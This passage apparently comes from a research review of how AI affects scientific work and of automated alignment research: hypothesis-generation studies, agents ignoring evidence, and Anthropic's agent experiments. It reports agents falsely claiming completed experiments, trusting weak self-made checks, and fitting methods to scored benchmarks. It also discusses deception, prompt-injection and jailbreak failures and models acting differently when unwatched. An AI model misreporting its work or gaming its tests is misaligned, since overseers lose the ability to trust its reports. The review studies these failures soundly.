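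These results can both be true. If 100 scientists each move to a topic with plenty of data, where AI tools work best, each may publish more while the group studies fewer questions. But the narrowing is small compared with the difference in output. Also, most of the AI in these papers was a tool for a particular analysis rather than an agent that chose what to study.

It is also uncertain how much of either difference AI caused. Productive scientists with large budgets may adopt new tools first, and would have published more anyway. Topics with plenty of data may have been attracting researchers for other reasons. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause. A stronger test would be to give AI tools to some laboratories and not others, preferably at random, and follow both groups.

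In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) disowned a 2024 paper by one of its doctoral students about an AI tool at a US company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder, the paper reported that teams with the tool produced 44 per cent more new materials, 39 per cent more patents and 17 per cent more product innovations. It had become widely known before any journal had published it. MIT stated in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom the paper acknowledged in a footnote, had reported concerns to MIT and asked people to stop relying on the findings.

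AI may still help laboratories, but the large-scale evidence from working laboratories consists mostly of correlations like those of Hao and colleagues. Anyone who cited the materials study to show that AI speeds up discovery, or how it affects scientists' work, needs other evidence.

Even if AI narrows a field, researchers may still catch every error that matters for safety. Hao and colleagues note that when more people work on the same questions, they may replicate and extend one another's results faster. Suppose alignment researchers reduce their topics from 20 to ten. If the other ten were unpromising, the field loses little and gains more checks on the rest. If one of them was how models behave when they believe nobody is watching, the field may have lost its best chance of finding a dangerous flaw. A measure of how wide a range of topics the papers cover would be the same in both cases.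 Researchers could learn more by listing flaws eventually found in published alignment results and checking whether those in crowded topics were found sooner.

### Ideas that scientists judged for themselves

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked scientists to judge AI-generated ideas about their own research. The researchers collected 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before peer review), mostly in biology and medicine, with some in social science and chemistry. They used a model to extract the background, question and hypotheses from each preprint, and discarded any background or question that revealed too much about the hypotheses. They then gave 26 language models only the background and question, and asked for as many hypotheses as the preprint had.

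Authors who agreed to take part each received five of these hypotheses, chosen to differ from one another. They rated each hypothesis for novelty, feasibility, likelihood of being true and their own willingness to pursue it. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 supplied the 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

Bao and colleagues use "diverge" to mean proposing ideas that differ from those of other models. The 19 non-reasoning models, which answer without working through the problem first, proposed hypotheses for the same paper that were more alike than those of any other group. Reasoning models proposed a wider range of ideas, scoring 0.15 on one measure of spread against 0.09 for the non-reasoning models, and did not differ significantly from people. The criticism about divergence therefore applies to the older, non-reasoning models, and the title of a later version of the paper, *Thousands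 of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, omits it.

This is encouraging for research agents, which mostly run on reasoning models. But the study compared different models, whereas Anthropic's AARs are copies of one model and have tended to converge on one training method. Different hypotheses can also share a mistake. For example, five agents might each give a different explanation of why a training method makes a model more honest, but all assume that the benchmark measures honesty.

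To "negate" is to propose that something has no effect. Bao and colleagues counted only actual predictions of no effect, not the formal null hypothesis that every study tests against. In one example, the human authors expected that changing the political mix of people's social media feeds for six months would not alter their hostility to the other party. GPT-4o predicted that more opposing content would reduce the hostility, and o3 predicted that the effect would depend on how partisan people already were. Human authors predicted no effect in 0.8 per cent of the papers, while nearly all the models did so for less than 0.4 per cent. In about 91 per cent of the cases where the human authors predicted no effect, none of the 26 models did.

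The gap also appeared in a check on 10,000 journal articles from 2026 that had no preprint, which the models were very unlikely to have seen in training. But it may have causes other than a lack of imagination. The prompt asked for "publishable" and "novel" hypotheses, which may have discouraged predictions of no effect. The human hypotheses came from finished papers, and Bao and colleagues acknowledge that scientists often adjust a hypothesis after seeing the results. Some of the human predictions of no effect may have been written after an experiment found nothing, whereas the models could not run experiments.

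Alignment researchers need null hypotheses, such as "this training does not change what the model does when it thinks nobody is watching" and "this benchmark score does not predict the behaviour of a stronger model". An agent that seldom proposes nulls unprompted may seldom test them. Developers could tell some agents to propose them, but the agents would still have to judge which were worth testing.

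Bao and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in the abstracts of 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. The share that mentioned no null finding or null hypothesis had been falling, but rose sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. When the researchers had a model polish 100,000 older abstracts, the rate of null statements stayed the same, so AI editing alone is unlikely to explain the rise. AI may have influenced what people studied or chose to report, but the timing cannot prove it, because other things changed in those years, including a decline in pandemic research in medicine.

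The scientists were also more willing to pursue ideas that resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for quality ratings. Each extra point an idea received for likelihood of being true was associated with a 0.31-point increase in willingness to pursue it, compared with only 0.12 for each extra point for novelty. Senior scientists were less willing than junior ones to pursue AI ideas, although they rated the quality about the same. Some of the preference for similar ideas may be reasonable, since the scientists had already studied the question and had evidence for their own answer. But a group that chose agents' projects this way would tend to get more ideas that matched what it already believed.

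The ratings for novelty, feasibility and truth were lowest in social science. Bao and colleagues found no sign that a sample of training text covered the language of social science less well than that of other fields. They suspect that the models do worse where experts disagree, and cite a study by Lamers and colleagues of four million articles, which found the most open disagreement in the social sciences and humanities. Experts also disagree about conceptual alignment research, so agents may be unlikely to produce good ideas there, but nobody in this survey rated ideas about conceptual alignment.

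Third, AI judges agreed only weakly with the scientists. When they scored ideas one at a time, the correlation with the scientists' scores never exceeded 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement, and most of their scores were a little above the middle of the rating scale. They did better when choosing between two ideas, matching the scientist's preference 53 to 61 per cent of the time, though their answers changed when the researchers reworded the question. By comparison, human reviewers of conference papers agreed with one another about 61 per cent of the time.

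AI judges also rated AI ideas as more novel than human ones, by 1.1 points for one model and 2.3 for another. They may be partly right, since more than 100 language-technology researchers in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) also found AI ideas more novel, though by only about 0.6 points. Predicting which ideas will interest scientists is hard. In *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (2024), 110 research group leaders rated AI suggestions and found about a quarter highly interesting. They rated suggestions built from pairs of concepts that a program predicted would attract citations no higher than those built from random pairs.

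A research programme that generates thousands of ideas needs a way to filter them, and these models would have filtered them poorly. The models in the survey included o3 and o4-mini, which date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. Bao and colleagues also got better results by training a small model on the scientists' ratings. Its biology version picked the idea that the scientist had rated more novel 69 per cent of the time. But a filter trained this way would also learn the experts' mistakes, as the AI does in Yudkowsky's imagined essay contests.

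## Experiments on how AI agents handle evidence and analogy

In most real research, nobody can say what an agent should have concluded from a result, because nobody knew the answer at the time. Experimenters can instead give agents problems with known solutions, or data the experimenters have altered, and check whether the agents' conclusions follow the evidence.

### Evidence that agents collected but did not use

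*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 25,000 agent runs on tasks from eight scientific domains. In four domains the agents mostly carried out a known procedure, such as a molecular simulation. In three others they had to form and test hypotheses to identify the ions in a solution, work out a molecule's structure from its spectra or infer the layout of a hidden electrical circuit. In the eighth they planned how to synthesise a molecule.

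The agents ran on GPT-4o (2024), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) or GPT-OSS-120B (2025). Each model worked inside two scaffolds, which are software that passes a model's requests to tools and returns the results. In one scaffold, ReAct, the model writes out its reasoning alongside each request. The other handles the requests separately, in a fixed format.

To study the agents' reasoning, the researchers turned the record of each run, called a trace, into a diagram:

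1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the trace in overlapping stretches of 20 messages. It labelled the hypotheses, tests, pieces of evidence and judgements, and the points where the agent committed itself to an answer.
2. In a second pass, it linked the labelled items. For example, it linked a test to the evidence it produced, and that evidence to any hypothesis it supported or contradicted.
3. A program searched the diagram for patterns. It counted evidence as ignored if no link led from it to a later judgement, hypothesis or commitment.

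Agents ignored evidence in 68 per cent of the annotated traces. They revised a belief after seeing evidence against it in 26 per cent, and used several independent tests on one hypothesis in 7 per cent. According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, the first figure counts tasks in which an agent ignored evidence at least once. The article puts the number of annotated tasks at 619, while the paper gives 626 traces.

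In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 suspected that an unknown molecule was a particular ester. It simulated the ester's spectrum and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum showed three. It wrote that the molecule therefore wasn't this ester. Two messages later it submitted the ester as its final answer, reasoning that simulations are only approximate.

The example is clear, but the percentages depend heavily on how evidence was counted. The annotating model had to label every tool result as evidence, including routine ones such as a list of files, and to leave out uncertain links. Both rules make ignored evidence look more common. They may explain why the rate of ignored evidence was highest (82 per cent) in the procedural domains, where many results need no interpretation, and only 60 per cent in the domains that required hypotheses. Three experts reviewed 25 of the traces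 and agreed with the model's annotations on about 96 per cent of items. But they reviewed labels and links that the model had already made, so their agreement is weaker evidence about the links it left out.

The 26 per cent figure is also hard to interpret, since an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise. The rates for individual models are unreliable too. An appendix table shows Claude Sonnet 4.5 revising its beliefs after refutation in 41 per cent of traces, but the accompanying text gives 4 per cent.

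No human scientists attempted the tasks. N. M. Anoop Krishnan, one of the researchers, told Science News that people revisit their hypotheses as results come in, whereas AI does not. Dunbar's recordings suggest a smaller difference. The biologists he recorded usually blamed the method the first time a result contradicted their predictions, so their meetings would probably show plenty of ignored evidence too if they were labelled in the same way. But the biologists often questioned their theories when the result recurred, so a fairer comparison would look at what agents do when they get the same contradictory result a second time.

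### The model and the software around it

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that a better scaffold, the software around the model, would do little to improve how agents handle evidence, because the model accounted for 41.4 per cent of the explained variance and the scaffold for 1.5 per cent. But these figures are about how often agents completed their tasks, and don't directly measure how they treated evidence. The researchers measured each model's reasoning ability with separate questions about each domain, then used it to predict success, along with the type of task, the scaffold and other factors. Reasoning ability accounted for the 41.4 per cent, and the domain and breadth of the task for another 30.1 per cent.

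All the traces in the analysis of evidence came from ReAct, so we can't tell from them whether the scaffold affects how agents use results. Two experts labelled a separate set of 773 traces from both scaffolds by hand, and most of the behaviours they recorded, such as planning or looping, varied more with the model than with the scaffold. But both scaffolds were simple and fairly similar, and the study did not test, for example, a team of agents in which one reviews another's conclusions.

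In another experiment, agents started with steps from an earlier run inserted into their history. When they had to build a machine-learning model, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to raise their success rate. When they had to work out a molecule's structure or identify ions, they improved only if they received nearly all of a successful run. Late steps from a failed run cut their success rate on these last two kinds of task to 12 per cent or less.

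Agents therefore seem to have trouble abandoning a mistake they inherit, although an agent that takes over a failed ion test also has less of the sample left. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers could have the same trouble if an early entry in their memory file gives the wrong cause for a failure and later sessions build on it.

### Changing the data to see whether the answer changes

An agent can ignore its data and still answer correctly if it already knows the answer. Zhang and Li tested for this in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), using 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in single cells. They prepared several versions of the data for each question and ran the same agent on all of them.

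One question is which gene was used to identify endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) in the human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7.

| Version of the data | What Zhang and Li did | Answer the data support |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Left the gene measurements unchanged | PECAM1 |
| Withdrawn | Deleted PECAM1 | None |
| Reversed | Swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 | PAX7 |

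Their measure, evidence-grounded accuracy, gives credit only when an agent does all of the following:

- answers correctly on the intact data;
- changes its answer, or reports that the data cannot settle the question, when the evidence is missing;
- switches to the newly supported answer when the evidence is reversed.

On this question, all 16 runs chose PECAM1 with the intact data, so ordinary accuracy was 100 per cent. All 16 also chose PECAM1 after Zhang and Li had deleted it from the data, but three reported that the data were insufficient to decide. Five runs, including those three, switched to PAX7 when the values were swapped. Only three runs met every condition, so evidence-grounded accuracy was 3/16, or 19 per cent.

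Across all 18 questions, agents running on three Claude models averaged 95 per cent with the data and 83 per cent without it. Their evidence-grounded accuracy averaged 41 per cent. Agents running on two GPT models scored similarly.

| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed data | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
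| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

Haiku, the least accurate model, had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy. This may be because it had learned fewer of the answers in training, though the comparison covers too few models to be statistically significant. Part of Haiku's lead came from cases where the evidence was missing and it changed its answer without giving a reason.

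To test whether prior knowledge was interfering with the agents' use of evidence, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions. Accuracy without data fell from 87 to 27 per cent, about what guessing would achieve, while accuracy with data barely changed. Agents followed reversed evidence 93 per cent of the time, up from 58 per cent. So they could analyse the data, but when they recognised the genes they often gave the answer they already knew.

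An alignment agent could do the same with a well-known training method. If dozens of papers report that the method reduces deception, the agent may conclude that it worked again even when the new results show otherwise. Agents that have read more of the literature could be more prone to this error.

### Noticing without acting

In one run on the endothelial question, Claude Opus 5.5 observed that PECAM1 "is not in the dataset's gene list" and then chose it as "the only option left". Zhang and Li call this noticing without acting. When Zhang and Li withdrew the evidence, the Claude agents reported in 35 per cent of runs that the question could not be answered from the data, but in 84 per cent of those runs they still gave the original answer.

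The test format partly explains this, because the agents had to choose one of the options. When Zhang and Li added the option "the provided data are insufficient", the original answer earned less than half as much credit on withdrawn data as before, and accuracy on intact data stayed the same. A person taking a multiple-choice exam would also pick the most likely answer and perhaps write a note in the margin. This becomes a problem if someone records the answer without the note, much as scientists drop the qualifications from a claim once they accept it.

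It can also be reasonable to keep an answer that the data contradict. Suppose a biologist thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the textbooks are wrong and PAX7 really marks these cells, and a 2 per cent chance that someone has swapped two labels in the file. After seeing the reversed data, the biologist should still think a swap twice as likely as a discovery. The biologist would have been right here, because Zhang and Li had swapped the values. The endothelial question is also about which marker "was used" in a study, and altering the file does not change which marker the study used.

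A careful scientist who kept the original answer would say that the data looked wrong, but most of the runs that kept it never mentioned a conflict. Even when a reversal looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of two cell types, the agents switched their answer only 67 per cent of the time. They also had to state how well the data supported their answer, and these statements were more informative. The agents claimed full support in only 13 per cent of the runs where they kept the old answer after a reversal, compared with 84 per cent of those where they switched.

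By default, AI judges favoured runs that ignored the reversed data. Zhang and Li gave two models the original answer key and a shortened record of each run, without telling them that the data might have been altered. The chance that a judge scored a run that followed the reversed data above one that ignored it was 10 to 12 per cent, where 50 per cent would mean no preference. When the instructions added that matching the key was not enough, the chance rose to 83 per cent for the Claude judge and 73 per cent for the GPT judge.

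### Right answers for the wrong reasons

An agent may use its data, get a correct result and still explain it wrongly. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, studied this with a simulated particle detector in ice. Particles passing the detector give off light, and the agents had to find out whether the arrival times of the photons could distinguish muons from electrons. One measure that works is the share of photons that arrive very early:

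early fraction = photons arriving within W nanoseconds of the first / all photons detected

When W is 1 and the particles pass 10 metres away, the early fraction is about 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons, so muons produce the sharper initial burst.

Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 received the question without any hint about what to measure. Three of them calculated an early fraction, but defined "early" as the first 20 to 25 per cent of each event's own duration. This measure separated the particles well at 10 metres, where it gave 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. The agents attributed the difference to a sharper burst from electrons, but the actual cause was that electrons produce far more photons, a few of which arrive very late and stretch the event. If nine photons arrive over 20 nanoseconds and a tenth arrives after 100, 90 per cent of them fall in the first quarter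 of the event, even without a sharp burst. At 25 metres the measure gave 0.51 for both particles.

Eulig calls this pattern "correct answer, wrong mechanism". It appeared in 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 with two other models, although the abstract of *Position* on the conference's website says 4 of 8. The 20 runs were divided equally among four sets of instructions:

| Instructions | Runs with a correct answer but wrong mechanism | What else happened |
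|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 3 of 5 | No agent found a timing measure that worked at all distances |
| Five steps, including "what could be wrong" | 0 of 5 | All tried an early fraction, but four used windows too wide to show the difference |
| The correct formula | 0 of 5 | All five used it successfully |
| Background containing a false claim | 1 of 5 | All five rejected the false claim |

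The five steps may have helped the agents avoid false explanations, but with so few runs the difference could easily be due to chance. These instructions also fixed the distances, so the agents had to test their measures at 25 metres. The four agents with wide windows calculated roughly the right quantity, but they had chosen to look only at windows of 5 nanoseconds or more, so they missed a strong pattern and discarded the quantity.

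In the last row, all five agents checked the false claim against the data and rejected it, but one of them then defended its own preferred measure with claims that its tables contradicted. For example, it put the spread in muon arrival times at 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own figure for 10 metres was 6.7 nanoseconds. So an agent that corrects other people's mistakes will not necessarily check its own claims as carefully.

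Eulig recommends testing an explanation under conditions where it might fail. Suppose an agent finds that a training method improves a model's honesty score and concludes that the model has become more honest. If the model has only learned to give shorter answers, with fewer chances to say something false, the explanation will fail on questions that need long answers. Rerunning the original benchmark would not reveal this.

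### Unsolved research problems

The experimenters knew the answers to all these tasks. For *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, each proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents each wrote papers on 15 of these problems, from quantum computing to plasma physics. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed at least one integrity test. The most common failures were mismatches between the paper and its code (90 papers), numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence (85) and claims to have completed work the agent had not done (68).

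The standard was strict, because a paper failed if it missed a single condition. Of the papers graded, 128 lacked a required file or record. Nobody has graded papers by human scientists in the same way, and many might also fail. But falsely claiming to have run an experiment is serious by any standard. Newer models did this much less often than older ones.

| Model | Integrity conditions met | Papers that met all of them | Papers with false claims of completed work |
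|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 60% | 0 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89% | 6 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 98% | 11 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

GPT-6-Astra also graded the papers, so it may have favoured its own work. But such a bias can't explain the improvement from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, which suggests that developers can reduce this kind of dishonesty quickly.

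Lee and colleagues also read the full records of 64 runs, and in 58 of them the agent accepted a weak check as proof that its work was complete. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four types of mathematical function at two settings, but the program it wrote to launch the experiments omitted all four at one setting. The agent then wrote a second program to check for missing results, but took the list of expected experiments from the first program. The checker reported 41 of 41 complete, and the agent relied on it in later reviews. A comparison with the original plan would have exposed the gap.

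In 34 of the 64 runs, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but reported the shortfall instead of fixing it. For example, GPT-5.6-Sol admitted that its method needed more data than the target allowed and that it performed worse than the existing method on all three new materials, but wrote the paper anyway. Lee and colleagues count this as a failure because the agent had no time limit and could have tried another method. But this is much less worrying than a false claim, since readers learn that the method fell short.

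### Near and distant analogies

The biologists in Dunbar's recordings drew almost all their analogies from nearby cases. Psychologists often test near analogy with strings of letters. If "a b c" becomes "a b d", then "i j k" should become "i j l". In 2023 Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy problem, including this one. But the alphabet is very common in models' training data, so Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell repeated the test with altered alphabets. GPT-3 and two successors did much worse, while people were about as accurate as before.

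In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) repeated this kind of test on newer models. Suppose an invented alphabet begins m, q, a, t, z. If "m q a" becomes "m q t", then "q a t" should become "q a z", because z follows t. A model that relied on the ordinary alphabet would get this wrong. Each model answered 600 problems that used neighbouring letters and 600 that used letters two places apart.

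| Model | Neighbouring letters | Letters two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 97% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81% | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64% | 63% |
| GLM-5.3 | 59% | 30% |

In an earlier study, people scored 51.5 per cent on the harder version, so most of these models now do better. The objection that models only remember the alphabet no longer applies to the best of them. But the test covers only one scrambled alphabet and six rules, and each problem supplies both of the cases to compare.

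Distant analogies were harder for the models tested in *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026). Its 200 puzzles show coloured grids before and after a change, and solvers must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each rule comes from something familiar. One puzzle is about melting, though the solver isn't told so. Teal squares stand for ice and red squares for hot water. Ice melts only where it touches hot water, and the total amount of water stays the same.

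Eighty undergraduates solved 58 per cent of the puzzles they attempted, with one try at each. Four models from late 2025 had up to 12 tries, and the best of them, GPT-5.2, solved 48 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro solved 29 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 only 7 per cent. Chen, Wang and Wang left each model's reasoning effort at its default setting, which may have lowered some of their scores, and newer models may do better. The puzzles also favour people because the designers chose subjects students would know and, where several rules fitted, preferred the one that seemed most natural to people.

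Thinking of the right analogy did not guarantee a correct answer. The correlation between identifying a puzzle's subject and solving it was only 0.39, because students still had to work out the details and fill in the grid without mistakes. Models also have trouble using analogies. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) found that they often represent the relation between two things internally, but that applying it to a new case can be as hard as recognising it.

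Scientists also have to come up with useful analogies, and models tend to repeat themselves when asked to do this. Shen, de Sousa and colleagues (2026), in *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models*, asked ten models for ten varied analogies to each of a large set of sentences and stories. The ten analogies typically came from only two or three subject areas. For example, given a sentence beginning "Don't judge a person", models kept returning to books and quiet rivers. Different models also often chose similar subjects. Prompts that asked for more variety produced it, but the AI model that rated the analogies' quality tended to score them lower.

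The study didn't compare models with people, who might also think of a book first. It used everyday language and literary metaphors, so it can't show how well models find analogies for a scientific problem. Variety alone has limited value, since models can find a superficial resemblance between almost any two things. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that the strongest analogies lead to new predictions that researchers can test.

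An agent might compare a model that behaves well during safety tests to a driver who slows down for speed cameras. The analogy is obvious, but it suggests an experiment. If it holds, the model should behave worse when nothing in its instructions or surroundings resembles a test. The analogy would help an alignment team if the agent ran the experiment and accepted the result.

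## Automated alignment research in practice

In 2026 Anthropic gave agents real alignment problems and let them work for days with little guidance. A program scored every attempt, so the agents could always tell whether they had raised the score. Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, has watched smaller teams of agents more closely, including a team whose work was hard to score. OpenAI has estimated how often agents finish the research tasks that its staff delegate.

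### A strong model with a weak teacher

People may have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Researchers can study a small version of this problem by having a weak model teach a stronger one. In April, Wen and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents look for better ways to do this. The student model had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. It was trained only on the guesses of a teacher about an eighth of its size, without seeing the correct choices. A student that imitates the teacher will copy its mistakes, but one that draws on what it already knows may become more accurate than the teacher.

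Wen and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the same student reaches when trained on the correct answers. Suppose the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the ceiling is 80 per cent. A student that reaches 64.6 per cent has a PGR of 0.23, and one that reaches 79.4 per cent has a PGR of 0.97.

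The accuracies in this example are invented, but the PGRs are real. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best method recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

This comparison favours the agents, because the two researchers were improving existing methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones and had many more hours. The agents could also submit as many attempts as they liked and see the score of each, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. The methods' results on problems the agents had not worked on are a better guide. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 on maths problems and 0.47 on coding problems, and the coding score was still double the human result. The second-best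 method achieved 0.75 on maths but made the student worse at coding.

Wen and colleagues also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. It raised the score by half a point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report it had reached 0.78 in the original experiment. The researchers suspect that their way of reading the larger model's preferences was too crude. One failed attempt is weak evidence about the other methods, though Wen and colleagues also concluded that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

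Some of the agents' habits resembled those of the biologists Dunbar recorded. When a method scored badly, an agent could read the training records, find that poor settings had made the training unstable, and try again. A simpler search program that received only the score might have dropped the idea. The biologists also suspected the procedure first, but they questioned their theories when a result recurred, and one cannot tell from a score whether the agents did the same.

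The agents worked best when they could organize their own work. In early trials, Wen and colleagues had some agents follow fixed steps from proposal to analysis, and these did worse than agents left to choose their own. Agents without a set procedure often ran a quick test of an idea's main assumption before running a full experiment. Agents also did better when each could browse a complete copy of the others' findings than when they used keyword search, which found only what they had thought to look for. Browsing may partly make up for alignment research having no equivalent of the biologists' gene database. All these observations come from development runs, which Wen and colleagues did not repeat at full scale.

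### Ten failures with benchmarks

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, moved on to ten known failures. Besides deception, these included sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document) and the leaking of private information. For each failure they chose a small, openly available model that had plenty of room to improve, and ran the following procedure:

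1. Four agents survey earlier research and write a guide to each relevant method.
2. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the survey, and each proposes a training method.
3. Each agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor, without using answers written by a stronger model.
4. A separate program scores the result on three to five benchmarks and rejects it if the model's general abilities have dropped sharply.
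5. The agents post their scores and code to the shared forum and leaderboard, then try again, for up to 48 hours.

The agents were hill-climbing, repeatedly making changes and keeping those that raised their score. The score was the geometric mean of the fraction of the gap closed on each benchmark. If a method closes 0.6 of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, the ordinary average is 0.4, but the geometric mean is zero. A method therefore had to make progress on every benchmark to get any score at all.

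For each failure, the researchers withheld one more benchmark from the agents. They also used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents conversations meant to provoke the failure and a judge scores the response from 1 (safe) to 10. The top method on the leaderboard outperformed the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures. The methods the researchers selected also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and outperformed the untrained model in almost all the Petri audits.

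The size of the improvement depended on the failure and on how the researchers measured it. The agents closed 82 per cent of the gap on the deception benchmarks but only 26 per cent on the sycophancy benchmarks. In the audits, the winning method for prompt injection lowered the audit score from 8.7 to 2.1. The winning method for deception lowered it only from 7.5 to 5.7, and a method from the middle of the leaderboard did about as well, at 5.4. The agents may therefore have made half of their gains on the deception benchmarks without making the model any more honest. But Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two failures, so they cannot tell whether progress stopped or merely slowed.

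The researchers also showed the importance of using several benchmarks. When a team worked on a single test of prompt injection, its best method closed 71 per cent of the gap on that test. On two other tests of the same failure, it closed 2 per cent of one gap and widened the other by 12 per cent. The result was similar for three larger teams that each worked on one jailbreak benchmark. Each team raised its score on its own benchmark, but the winning methods made almost no difference, on average, on benchmarks the teams had not seen.

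On all ten failures, the chosen method made the model's behaviour safer but made it worse at following precise instructions, such as how to format an answer. On five of them, the drop was between 9.5 and 12 percentage points. These methods still passed the check on general abilities because the test was too small to distinguish such drops from chance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse in those abilities but can't show that the model is as able as before.

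### The comparison with human ideas

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers for ideas. Each had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea, and they submitted 30, covering seven of the ten failures. The team implemented the ideas, trained the model three times with each, and scored the results as they had scored the agents' methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it.

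The human researchers never saw a score, so they could not correct their ideas. This matters a great deal when failing one benchmark reduces the whole score to zero. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. A researcher who had seen that result might have fixed the idea in an afternoon. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison, and note that researchers at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas.

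The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods all truly closed 0.30 of the gap, and chance moved each measured score up or down by about 0.05, the highest score would be around 0.43. The agents' methods did differ in quality, and they improved on held-out tests too, so luck cannot explain everything. But these scores don't show how far ahead of the human ideas the agents really were.

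On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gave without pressure, using answers the model had written itself. The researcher also focused the training on questions where the model gave in. The agent paired true and false statements in otherwise identical prompts, so that the model would learn to correct the false ones without contradicting everything. Both could build on earlier papers about this kind of training.

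Starting from a researcher's idea did not help the agents either. In 30 runs they implemented such an idea and then developed it, and they scored about the same as in 30 runs where they chose their own starting idea. But both groups read the same survey of earlier research, and people had presumably written most of that research. The experiment shows that these agents needed no further advice on how to raise a score, at least on problems with a substantial literature, but it can't show whether they could have worked out which score to raise.

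### Agents that settle on the same method

Both Anthropic teams found that agents' ideas soon became similar. In August, 98 per cent of the methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following the most prominent earlier work. For reducing power seeking, 95 per cent trained the model to prefer one answer over another. But on two failures, the agents switched to a different kind of training about halfway through because it scored better.

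The two projects differ on whether people can or should keep agents from crowding into a few approaches. In April, Wen and colleagues gave each of nine agents a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as examining the model's internals or reweighting the training examples. Those agents kept exploring different approaches and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.97. Nine other agents, given no directions, crowded into a few approaches and recovered less of the gap, though still almost three times as much as the human researchers.

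Chen and colleagues tried something similar on jailbreaks in August, with 21 teams of five agents. Seven teams received no human idea, seven received one idea to share, and seven received a different idea for each agent. The researchers sorted the agents' methods into eight families and measured variety on a scale from 0 bits, when every method belongs to one family, to 3 bits, when all eight are used equally. The teams with five ideas began at 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for those with one, but lost this advantage within about 20 methods. In the second half of the run, all three groups were near 0.4 bits, roughly what a team would score if 92 per cent of its methods came from one family and the rest from another. The teams without human ideas finished with the highest average score, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

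The August result is stronger evidence than the April comparison because it comes from seven teams of each kind rather than one. But the problems also differed. Many papers explain how to make a model resist jailbreaks, so five agents that read them could reasonably settle on similar methods. Fewer researchers had worked on training a strong model with a weak teacher, and several approaches that Wen and colleagues expected to fail worked. Assigned directions may help more when nobody yet knows which approach is best.

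Variety wasn't correlated with success across the ten failures either. In each run the agents earned about 80 per cent of their final score in the first quarter, while their ideas were still fairly varied. Chen and colleagues therefore call the exploratory phase the productive part of a run. However, variety fell only slightly on average during a run, and early gains are usually easier than later ones, so the timing is weak evidence that exploration produced the early gains.

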